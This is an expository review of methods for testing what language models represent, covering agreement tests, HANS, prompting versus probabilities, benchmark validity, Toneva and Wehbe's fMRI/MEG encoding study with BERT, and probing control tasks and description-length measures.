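| Simple agreement | The author laughs / laugh | 94 | 79 | 96 |
| Across a short phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 84 | 50 | 78 |
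| "Ever" needs a negative | No / Most students have ever lived here | 40 | 6 | 98 |

The 6% in the last row is much worse than guessing. Marvin and Linzen suggest this is because "most students" is probably a more common phrase than "no students", which is unrelated to the rule about "ever". The two sentences differ in how common their openings are as well as in grammaticality, so the pair isn't really minimal. The LSTM seems to have had the same problem. It gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but not by enough to make up for the unusual beginning.

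Agreement tests soon became a standard check on new networks, and Toneva and Wehbe used them to evaluate a change to BERT suggested by brain recordings. These tests cover grammar, but the same design also works for meaning. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) included 395 sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

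To test whether a network has kept track of who did what, a researcher could write "The dog chased the cat. The animal that ran away was the" and compare the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". Plausibility alone won't reveal this, because either animal can chase the other. As with a probe, the test also needs the passive version, because a network that always picks the last animal mentioned would pass the active one. It is unclear how many such variations are enough.

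### Right answers for the wrong reason

McCoy and colleagues built a test around this worry for networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network might get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. A network using the word-matching method would also wrongly answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

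The shortcut usually works. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used for training, 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. They wrote a new set called HANS, in which half the pairs follow the shortcut and half break it. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time where the second sentence did follow. The results where it did not follow were as follows, with guessing at 50%:

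| How the second sentence relates to the first | Example of a false inference | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 16% |
| Repeats a run of words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 4% |
| Repeats a whole clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 16% |

When the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", BERT scored 0%. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers, unlike BERT, were almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair. They averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%.

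McCoy and colleagues thought that BERT probably did distinguish subjects from objects despite its errors on HANS, since it did well on agreement tests that require the distinction. They suspected that BERT had not learned from MNLI how to apply it, so they added 30,000 HANS-style sentence pairs to the training set and trained BERT again. Its accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in every category. On the ordinary MNLI test, it rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

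Two versions of BERT scored almost the same on the standard test, though only one of them wrongly judged that "the doctors visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctors". This clearly shows how little a benchmark score may reveal about whether a model distinguishes who did what to whom in a sentence.

The perfect score after retraining may also reflect a shortcut. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out of the added examples the passive sentences from which the second sentence follows, but kept those from which it doesn't. BERT then got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned to answer no whenever it saw a passive. Newer models' scores are harder to interpret because HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences, or others like them, may be in the training text.

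### Wrong answers because of the question

A network can also fail a test of something it has learned. Hu and Levy tested models on the same sentences in two ways. In the direct method, they gave a model the start of a sentence and read off the probabilities of possible next words. In the prompting method, they put the sentence in a prompt with a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?" and read off the probabilities of the answers. To do well with prompting, a model must interpret the question and report on its own predictions as well as make them.

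Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5, with tasks on predicting words, plausibility and grammar. The direct method nearly always did as well or better, though prompting did better in a few cases, including some of the plausibility results for the GPT-3.5 models. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. So a wrong answer to a question about grammar is poor evidence that the model hasn't learned the grammar.

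This weakens one of the main advantages of behavioural tests, which is that they need no access to a model's internals. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but the direct method requires the model's word probabilities, which companies can withhold. OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

Psychologists face the same problem with children, who can fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't remember all of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the psychologists' term "task demands" for such obstacles. In one of their test items, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. Hu and Frank scored each model both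 on the answer it wrote and on whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The second method is less demanding because a model can pass even if it would have written something else.

They measured the gap between an easier and a harder format as a difference in log odds:

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the accuracy in the less demanding format and p₂ in the more demanding one. If a model gets 80% and 50%, the gap is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39.

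Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap generally shrank as the models got larger. The effect was statistically significant for number puzzles, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. On two of the tasks, Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training and found that the less demanding format revealed its abilities earlier. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore have been present in smaller models that failed because they were tested in the more demanding format.

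The models in both experiments are now old, and the trend suggests that format matters less for much larger ones. But making a test less demanding often also makes it easier to pass without the relevant knowledge. With two options, random guessing gets about half the answers right, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that the options themselves may contain cues, such as one being a more common phrase.

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of scoring minimal pairs: asking the model, comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, and training a probe on the hidden states to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. They tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters in English, Chinese and German. On syntax, the probe scored 97%, while asking the model scored 56.1%, only slightly better than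 guessing. Comparing probabilities generally scored in between. All three methods scored higher on form than on meaning.

He and colleagues conclude that the probe comes closest to measuring what the models know about language, and suggest using it as the ground truth for the other two. This goes too far, because they trained the probe on labelled examples of the contrast it had to detect but gave the models no such training before asking them questions. The probe's advantage might come partly from those labels. The probe also cannot show that the models use the information it finds.

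Their finding about meaning is also narrow. The pairs contrast sentences such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture", so they test what a model has learned about the properties of objects, not whether it can follow a story. The results show that form was easier than this kind of meaning for a few fairly small models.

### What a benchmark score measures

Both kinds of mistake are failures of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. To see how well researchers avoid them, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). They distinguished the concept a benchmark is meant to measure from its task and its scoring method. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve word problems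 from school mathematics, and its score is the number of answers that match exactly.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the concept they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence for the construct validity of the benchmark, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About a fifth required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult to produce. More than a quarter relied at least partly on easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing an exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles numbers that make it harder.

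Their recommendations include defining the concept precisely, testing its parts one at a time, and separately measuring any other skill the task requires. If a model fails to answer in the right format, for example, researchers could test formatting separately. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for a concept as broad as high-level meaning, which has no agreed list of parts.

Another check uses several tests at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give related results, which is called convergent validity, and the pattern of relationships should distinguish that ability from others, which is called discriminant validity. In its simplest form, the underlying model is

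score on a test = weight × underlying ability + whatever is peculiar to that test

A change that took BERT from almost complete failure to success on HANS raised its MNLI score by only 0.3 points. If both tests measured an understanding of who did what to whom, the MNLI gain should have been much larger. Agreement between tests wouldn't guarantee that they measure this understanding either, because a model could use the same shortcut on both.

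### Equal outputs, different internals

Better tests would reduce these mistakes. A further argument is that no test of outputs, however well made, can settle what goes on inside a system. For example, two programs could add numbers in different ways. One adds the digits and carries, as children learn to do. The other looks up the answer in a table that covers every pair of numbers up to 99. Both give the same answer for every pair in the table, so testing them on those pairs would never show which program was which.

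The obvious reply is to ask for 100 plus 100. The broader the test, the fewer ways there are to pass it. A table of responses to every possible string of twenty words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10,000²⁰ or 10⁸⁰ entries, far more than any machine could hold. If a model handles new sentences, passives, paraphrases and long stories about unfamiliar people, it must be working something out from the text. And if it succeeds wherever a system that represents meaning would, it's not obvious what it could still lack.

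People sometimes misread a complicated sentence but recover if they have more time, so their mistakes don't show that they lack the grammar. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that language models' mistakes can't be explained this way, and that their behaviour "directly reflects their competence". Hu and Levy interpret this to mean that the same model given the same text always computes the same probabilities, so more time wouldn't help.

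Hu and Levy respond that a model's mistakes may disappear if the prompt contains a few examples, or if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Neither change alters the model's parameters, so the original failure can't have shown everything the model could do. This seems right, so "sufficiently broad behaviour" has to include different ways of asking as well as different questions.

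Adding more trials doesn't by itself make a behavioural test broader. Avitan and Golan found that their method still mistook one network for another after millions of odd-one-out judgements, and they suggest choosing pictures on which the networks disagree. HANS did something similar with sentences, concentrating on cases where following the grammar gives a different answer from matching the words.

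The reply is strong if the question is what a system can do with meaning. But Toneva and Wehbe asked what the numbers at particular layers represent, and an output depends on all the layers together. Two causal models could answer every question about a story correctly and still process it differently. One might build up a record of the situation as it reads, so that the hidden state at the last word already reflects where each character is and what they want. The other might keep little more than the words, and use attention to work out each answer from them when the question arrives. A researcher who looked for the situation in the hidden state at the end of the story would find it only in the first model.

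Researchers may be able to learn more about a model's general method without reading its hidden states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes an "inductive bias probe" which, unlike the probes described so far, examines how a model generalises when researchers train it further. They specify a world model, meaning a set of possible states and how they behave. They generate a small artificial data set consistent with it, fit the model being tested to that data, and look at what it predicts for new cases. They repeat this with many small data sets. For instance, a model that has learned about planetary orbits through Newton's laws should tend to extend new data in ways that fit those laws.

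The same idea could apply to sentences. Suppose you train a model to give an arbitrary label to "The dog chased the cat". If the model generalises by event, it should extend the label to "The cat was chased by the dog" more readily than to "The cat chased the dog". If it generalises by word order or by which words are present, it shouldn't show this preference. You would need many sentences and labels to tell these possibilities apart, but you wouldn't have to guess which layer to look in.

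However, you would have to specify the possible states in advance. This is easy for two animals and a chase, but nobody has a complete list of the states a novel's characters could be in, let alone rules for how one state leads to the next.

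## The case that tasks and annotations miss high-level meaning

People follow novels without a list of the states the characters could be in. Toneva and Wehbe wanted to take advantage of this. If readers' brains already represent the story, a researcher can compare a network with the readers and never has to write the list. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Tasks, word annotations and behavioural measures can show whether a network's hidden states contain a particular type of information.
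2. High-level meaning is difficult to capture in a task or a behavioural measure.
3. The human brain represents complex linguistic information as people read, and recordings of its activity can stand in for what it represents.
4. If a layer's hidden states predict the activity of a brain region, the layer and the region share information, so what researchers know about the region tells them something about the layer.

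They conclude that brain recordings can add something to the usual ways of interpreting a network.

Most of the paper is about the link between layers and brain regions, which Toneva and Wehbe support with imaging experiments and a check of their own. But they assert that high-level meaning is hard to capture in a task in a single sentence, with no citation or example of a task that failed. The previous sentence mentions word annotations as well as tasks, but this one mentions only tasks, so it isn't clear whether they thought annotations had the same problem.

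They also assert that the brain represents complex linguistic information during reading. Few people would dispute that, but a scanner might not detect that information. Even if tasks capture high-level meaning poorly, brain recordings could be worse.

### Why high-level meaning is hard to label

One decent reason to believe the unsupported claim is that there is no agreed set of labels for high-level meaning, as Wehbe's own earlier work illustrates. In *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions* (2014), Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book, and annotated each word with 195 features. Some features were the number of letters and the part of speech. Others identified the characters, how they moved, what else they did and what they felt. The researchers chose these story features to suit the chapter. They added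 a label for dialogue because the chapter has a lot of quoted speech, and left out location because it rarely changes. Part-of-speech labels carry over from one chapter to the next, but a different chapter might need a different list of story features.

Meaning also depends on how words are combined, which labels on separate words don't record. Labels for whole events could record this, but there would be a huge number of them. With 10 characters and 20 actions, there are 10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800 ways for one character to do something to another, and over three million possible sequences of two such events, even without counting the characters' motives.

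A task made of isolated sentences also leaves out most of the context that listeners use to understand a story. "She gave it back" could be the end of a long feud, but only someone who remembers the feud would understand that. Chang, Nastase and Hasson (2022), in *Information flow across the cortical timescale hierarchy during narrative construction*, point out that listeners have to combine information over several timescales at once, from words up to the whole narrative.

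Labelling is therefore laborious and incomplete, but possible. Wehbe and colleagues used their 195 features to predict brain activity, and with those predictions they could identify which of two unseen passages people were reading with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also distinguish the characters using activity in one region on the right side of the brain. So labels for some story-level information already existed for the same chapter that Toneva and Wehbe used five years later. They could have tested their claim directly by training a probe to predict those labels from BERT's hidden states, but they didn't.

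### From a Harry Potter chapter to a brain prediction

Toneva and Wehbe used two kinds of brain recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It can locate activity to within 2 or 3 millimetres, but the signal takes several seconds to develop. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures changes in the magnetic field outside the skull. It can take a thousand readings a second, but it can locate activity only to within several centimetres.

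Eight people read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in an fMRI scanner, and three read it during MEG. The chapter's 5,176 words appeared one at a time, for half a second each. The fMRI readers all already knew the books or the films, so they could draw on far more of the story than the chapter contained.

The same chapter covered the networks BERT, ELMo, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and Transformer-XL. ELMo has two LSTM layers and reads text in both directions. USE produces a single embedding for a whole passage, in this version by averaging. Transformer-XL is a 19-layer transformer that carries information forward from earlier stretches of text.

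For each word, Toneva and Wehbe ran the most recent k words through a network and stored the hidden state from one layer. The reader saw four words in the two seconds between scanner images, so they averaged the hidden states of those four words. Because the blood response peaks about six seconds after the words appear, they predicted each image from the averaged hidden states for the four images before it, joined end to end.

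An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's hidden states for the same text. An fMRI image consists of small cubes called voxels, here 3 millimetres across, and each reader had 25,000 to 31,000 of them in the cortex. Every voxel had its own regression, which finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the voxel's activity over time, and each row of Z holds the joined averages for one image. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is ridge regression. The penalty is essential because BERT's hidden states give 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights for each voxel, but the chapter lasts for only about 1,300 images. Without the penalty, the regression could fit its training data perfectly, including the noise.

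Toneva and Wehbe trained each encoding model on three quarters of the chapter and tested it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this until they had used every quarter as the test. They compared a recording of 20 images, or 40 seconds of reading, with two predictions, one for the words the person had read and one for another stretch chosen at random. The model was right if the prediction for the correct stretch was closer to the recording. They repeated this comparison many times for each small patch of neighbouring voxels.

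Some patches will score above 50% by luck. To estimate how many, Toneva and Wehbe counted the patches that were equally far below 50%, since only luck could have put them there. Suppose 1,000 patches score at least 60% and 30 score 40% or less. The formula adds one to the 30, which gives an estimate of 31 lucky patches, or 3.1%. They used the smallest margin above 50% that kept this share at or below 5%.

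A patch that passes this test has something in common with the network, but the test doesn't show what. Two stretches of 80 words can differ in almost any way. One might be mostly dialogue in short words, for example, and in the 2014 analysis, word length and activity in the visual cortex were enough to tell passages apart. Toneva and Wehbe therefore needed to know what each brain region does to interpret a match.

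### What a brain region can tell us

They took their map of the brain from an experiment published in 2011. Lerner, Honey and colleagues, in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, played people a seven-minute story. They also played it backwards, and with its words, sentences or paragraphs in random order. For each place in the brain, they measured how closely one listener's activity followed the average of the others. Early auditory areas responded consistently to every version. Other areas did so only when the sentences were intact, and some parietal and frontal areas only when intact paragraphs came in a meaningful order.

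From these results, Toneva and Wehbe divided the language areas into two groups. Word-level areas, in the temporal lobe and the lower part of the frontal lobe, respond to disconnected words as well as to longer passages. Passage-only areas, which include the angular gyrus and the precuneus, respond only to longer passages. If a layer predicts activity in a passage-only area, they infer that the layer contains information about longer passages.

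Lerner and colleagues measured how far back in time information could still affect a region's response. They warned that they had not designed the study to find "a words area or a sentences area". A region might depend on the last half minute of a story because it tracks the plot, the mood, or simply whether the listener is still paying attention. Their measure could also miss a region that responds to scrambled words differently in each person.

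Later evidence for the division is mixed. Blank and Fedorenko (2020), in *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, located each participant's language regions individually, then played the participants a story. They found that the temporal and lower frontal regions were all sensitive to both words and sentences. According to *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, areas outside this core network connect sentences into a coherent text. This fits the idea that the passage-only areas do something different, though Toneva and Wehbe had counted them as part of the language network.

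At a finer scale, Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Neural populations in the language network differ*, recorded from electrodes implanted in 22 patients and found groups of neurons that use information from about one, four or six words, interleaved across the language network. A single fMRI voxel contains a million or more neurons, so its signal can easily combine activity from several groups. The groups aren't evenly spread, however. MIT News reported that those with the shortest span were mostly in the posterior temporal lobe.

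#### A check on known properties

Toneva and Wehbe first tried the method on something they already knew, which is that an ELMo word embedding contains information about the word's length and part of speech. They predicted the MEG recordings from the embedding, from the property, and from the two joined together, and then calculated

shared accuracy = accuracy from embedding + accuracy from property − accuracy from both

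If the three accuracies were 70%, 65% and 72%, the shared accuracy would be 63%, compared with 50% if the embedding and the property had nothing in common. The embedding and word length shared accuracy over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. For part of speech, the overlap was at about 200 milliseconds, towards the front of the head. Both results agree with earlier research on when and where the brain processes these properties.

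The method works on word length and part of speech, but Toneva and Wehbe needed word annotations for these to find the overlap. Checking for high-level meaning in the same way would need labels for high-level meaning, which brain recordings were supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Reverse inference

Toneva and Wehbe warn against reverse inference, the common mistake of inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Suppose one experiment finds a region active when people count objects, and another finds it active during inner speech. It doesn't follow that people count by talking to themselves, because the region may do several things.

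Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), worked out how much such an inference is worth, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The example was Broca's area, a frontal region famous for its role in language. It was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that language is involved, given that the area is active, is

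P(language | active) = P(active | language) P(language) / [P(active | language) P(language) + P(active | other) P(other)]

If language and something else are equally likely beforehand, the probability of language given the activity is 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or about 0.69. Activity in one of the best-known language areas in the brain therefore only raises the odds from even to about 2.3 to 1, which is weak evidence by a convention that Poldrack cites. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with odds of 4.5 to 1 for a cube 4 millimetres wide.

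To avoid the mistake, Toneva and Wehbe interpret a match only if the region's function is well studied in similar tasks, or if they can show in the same experiment that the layer and a specific process explain some of the same activity. The MEG check uses the second criterion. The fMRI results depend on already knowing the region's function, and Toneva and Wehbe assume that the passage-only areas process long-range context. This precaution is sensible but limits what they can conclude. A layer that predicts a passage-only area might share the area's information about the plot, or something else that changes over a few sentences.

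### Layer depth and context length

With single-word embeddings, the encoding models predicted activity in the word-level areas, mainly in the temporal lobe. When Toneva and Wehbe gave ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL the last ten words, hidden states from a middle layer predicted activity in parts of both the word-level and the passage-only areas. This suggests that the middle layers keep information about the latest word while adding something about the words before it. USE's ten-word embeddings predicted activity in a much smaller part of the passage-only areas, perhaps because averaging is a crude way to combine words.

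Each prediction uses four earlier images with four words each, so even the single-word version gives the regression the embeddings of 16 words, averaged in groups of four. It doesn't include anything the network computed by combining the words. The ten-word version therefore seems to capture some effect of combination, though it also uses a few words from further back.

But ten words is too little context to follow a story. The story that Lerner and colleagues used has 608 words in 69 sentences and 11 paragraphs, or about nine words per sentence and 55 per paragraph, so a hidden state computed from ten words covers roughly one sentence.

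Toneva and Wehbe then varied the number of context words at every layer. For contexts longer than 15 words, the middle layers of all three networks predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers' predictions improved sharply as the context grew towards ten words, then got worse. Only Transformer-XL, which was designed to benefit from longer contexts, kept improving as the context grew.

BERT's first layer behaved unlike the first layers of the other networks. When Toneva and Wehbe measured BERT's later layers by their improvement over the first, the pattern looked more like Transformer-XL's. They suggest that BERT's first layer combines words in a way that limits how much of the longer context is retained.

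A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a network has lost track of the text. In a published NeurIPS (2019) review of the paper, one reviewer asked whether the fixed windows had distorted the results. Researchers train many of these networks on whole sentences, but a window of the last ten words usually starts in the middle of one.

The result about the middle layers has held up with a newer model. Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, scanned eight people during about three hours of conversation each and predicted their brain activity from a GPT model with 36 layers. Prediction accuracy rose and then fell with layer depth, and also as the context grew from 1 to 32 seconds.

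These experiments measure how much the preceding text helps to predict brain activity, but they don't show what the network represents about that text. Better prediction from longer contexts doesn't establish whether the hidden states distinguish a story in which the dog chases the cat from an equally long one in which the cat chases the dog.

### Making attention uniform

Toneva and Wehbe also used the brain recordings to choose a change to BERT. An attention step normally computes a score for each token and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. They replaced the matrices behind the scores with zeros, so that every score was 0. With n tokens, each one then gets the weight

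e⁰ / (n × e⁰) = 1/n

In a text of five tokens, each token counts for one fifth, regardless of which token it is. This change applied to one layer at a time, and the rest of BERT stayed the same.

Uniform attention made brain predictions worse in the deep layers, except the last. In layers 1 to 6, it improved predictions for contexts of up to 25 words, which Toneva and Wehbe had not expected. This improvement may have little to do with meaning. The fMRI signal blurs together several seconds of reading, and the encoding model averages hidden states in groups of four, so a layer that averages its input may resemble the blurred signal more closely.

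They then tested the altered versions of BERT on 13 agreement tasks of the kind Marvin and Linzen devised. They report that these models significantly outperformed the original on 8 of the 13 and matched it on 4 others, with gains of up to 8 percentage points. They take this as support for the whole approach, since a change that improved brain prediction also improved performance on language tasks.

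The eight wins are spread across three altered versions of BERT. The version with layer 1 altered has two, the one with layer 2 altered has two, and the one with layer 6 altered has four, and no single version beat the original on eight tests. Toneva and Wehbe corrected for the number of comparisons, so the wins probably aren't flukes. The table uses their figures for each altered layer, including those in their supplement. It counts the tests on which the altered model scored higher than, the same as or lower than the original, whether or not the difference was statistically significant. Gains and losses are in percentage points, and the average weights all 13 tests equally.

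| Altered layer | Higher | Same | Lower | Largest gain | Largest loss | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | – | – | – | 88.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 88.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 85.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 14 | 85.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 88.8 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 7 | 86.2 |

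Only the version with layer 6 altered has a higher average than the original, by 0.3 points. Altering layer 11, which was included as a contrast, harmed brain prediction the most, and Toneva and Wehbe point out that it also lowered the agreement scores. But altering layer 4 or 5 improved brain prediction and lowered the agreement scores more than altering layer 11 did. On a test of matching a word such as "himself" to a noun on the far side of a relative clause, the original scored 80%, against 68% with layer 4 altered and 66% with layer 5 altered. Toneva and Wehbe describe the results for layers 3 to 5 as "similar" to the ones they highlight, which overstates the similarity. Across these layers, better brain prediction is a poor guide to which changes improve BERT's grammar.

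One NeurIPS reviewer wasn't convinced that the altered models were clearly different from the original, and suspected that some other language task could have pointed to the same change without any brain data. The reviewer also wanted BERT retrained with the new attention, instead of altered after training. The area chair, who supported accepting the paper, called the agreement tests "a very esoteric task" and noted that finding correlations is very different from explaining how a network works.

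Even if one altered model had won all 13 grammar tests, that would not have shown that it captured high-level meaning better. Toneva and Wehbe's method was meant to reach high-level meaning, but they checked it with the kind of test they thought would miss it.

They left the study of "high level semantic information" to future work, and planned to start by finding out which brain areas respond to specific concepts. This would require recording where each concept appears in the text, much as Wehbe and colleagues had done by hand in 2014.

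## Does an accurate probe measure the concept it is named after?

Once someone has labelled a concept in a text, it is fairly easy to train a probe to predict the labels from a network's hidden states, but harder to work out what a good score means. A probe is a trained model too, so it may have learned the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. Even if the hidden states do contain the answer, the probe may be detecting a different concept that usually occurs with the intended one.

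### Memorising the labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the first problem. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's hidden states, using a scheme with 45 tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it fixed. "Dog" might be a preposition wherever it appears, and "chased" a plural noun. ELMo could not have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

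selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. The second and third probes are small neural networks with one intermediate layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Intermediate layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Intermediate layer of 10 numbers | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

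The largest probe has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear one. The extra weights improved its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, but they let it memorise random tags almost as well as it predicted the real ones. This low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags too, though not that it did, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

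Two layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that this helps a probe guess their parts of speech. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

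Some researchers dispute the use of selectivity to choose probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that the best system for a control task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. But people memorise a lot of language, such as the meanings of words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although its other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether a probe's success with random labels is due to the probe alone.

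Control tasks still catch mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colours of objects in one version of Llama had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but it did so 88.2% of the time on the control task. There are only about eight colours, so ten guesses can include all of them. Without the control, the experiment would have produced six false positives like this one.

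Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Suppose "dog" is the chaser in half the sentences and the chased in the other half. Memorising the word then doesn't help the probe find the chaser, so a control task that measures how well the probe memorises words is of little use here, even though the probe might still be relying on word order.

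### How many examples does the probe need?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so good predictions make the message short. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, one with 0.8 takes 0.32 bits, and one with 0.2 takes 2.32 bits.

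However, Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, and sending it costs bits as well. One solution is to train it along the way. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on them and use it to encode the next block, then train a new probe on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

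t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and K is the number of possible labels. The sum covers all the later labels, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, most of the labels take few bits to send, but if it has to memorise each word separately, the labels keep taking many bits for much longer.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two intermediate layers of 1,000 numbers each. Accuracy is in per cent and code length in thousands of bits.

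| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is because a word such as "love" always has the same random tag, but its real tag can be noun or verb, and its embedding is the same for both. Yet the random tags took 75% more bits to send. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

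Code length also helps with tasks closer to sentence meaning. Voita and Titov tested semantic roles such as agent, and compared ELMo with a copy that kept its word embeddings but had random weights above them. On the first layer, the probe's accuracy was 81.1% with embeddings alone, 84.4% with random weights and 91.9% with trained ones. The corresponding code lengths were 381, 365 and 212 thousand bits. The random weights gave almost a third of the trained weights' improvement over embeddings when measured by accuracy, but only about a tenth when measured by code length.

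Training made much less difference for coreference, which is even closer to following a story. The code shrank from 60 thousand bits with embeddings to 51 thousand with the trained first layer. Either ELMo, an old model, made coreference only slightly easier to extract, or a probe given just the two expressions misses much of what ELMo encodes about coreference.

A short code shows that the labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn from the hidden states, but that pattern may not be the named concept. A probe could learn the rule "the agent comes first" from very few examples.

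### Can hidden states add information?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection to asking how much information hidden states contain. A network computes its hidden states from the text and nothing else. Let S be a sentence, h its hidden states at some layer, and Z any property of the sentence. Processing can lose information about Z but never add any, so

I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; h)

Now assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, which is very likely when each state consists of hundreds of numbers. It is then possible in principle to work out the sentence from its hidden states. That is processing as well, so

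I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; S)

BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information as the input sentence does about grammar, and about who did what to whom. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different hidden states.

If a probe is meant to estimate this quantity, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. It also no longer makes sense to ask whether the hidden states contain the answer or the probe learned the task, because a probe that learns the task is extracting information the hidden states already contain.

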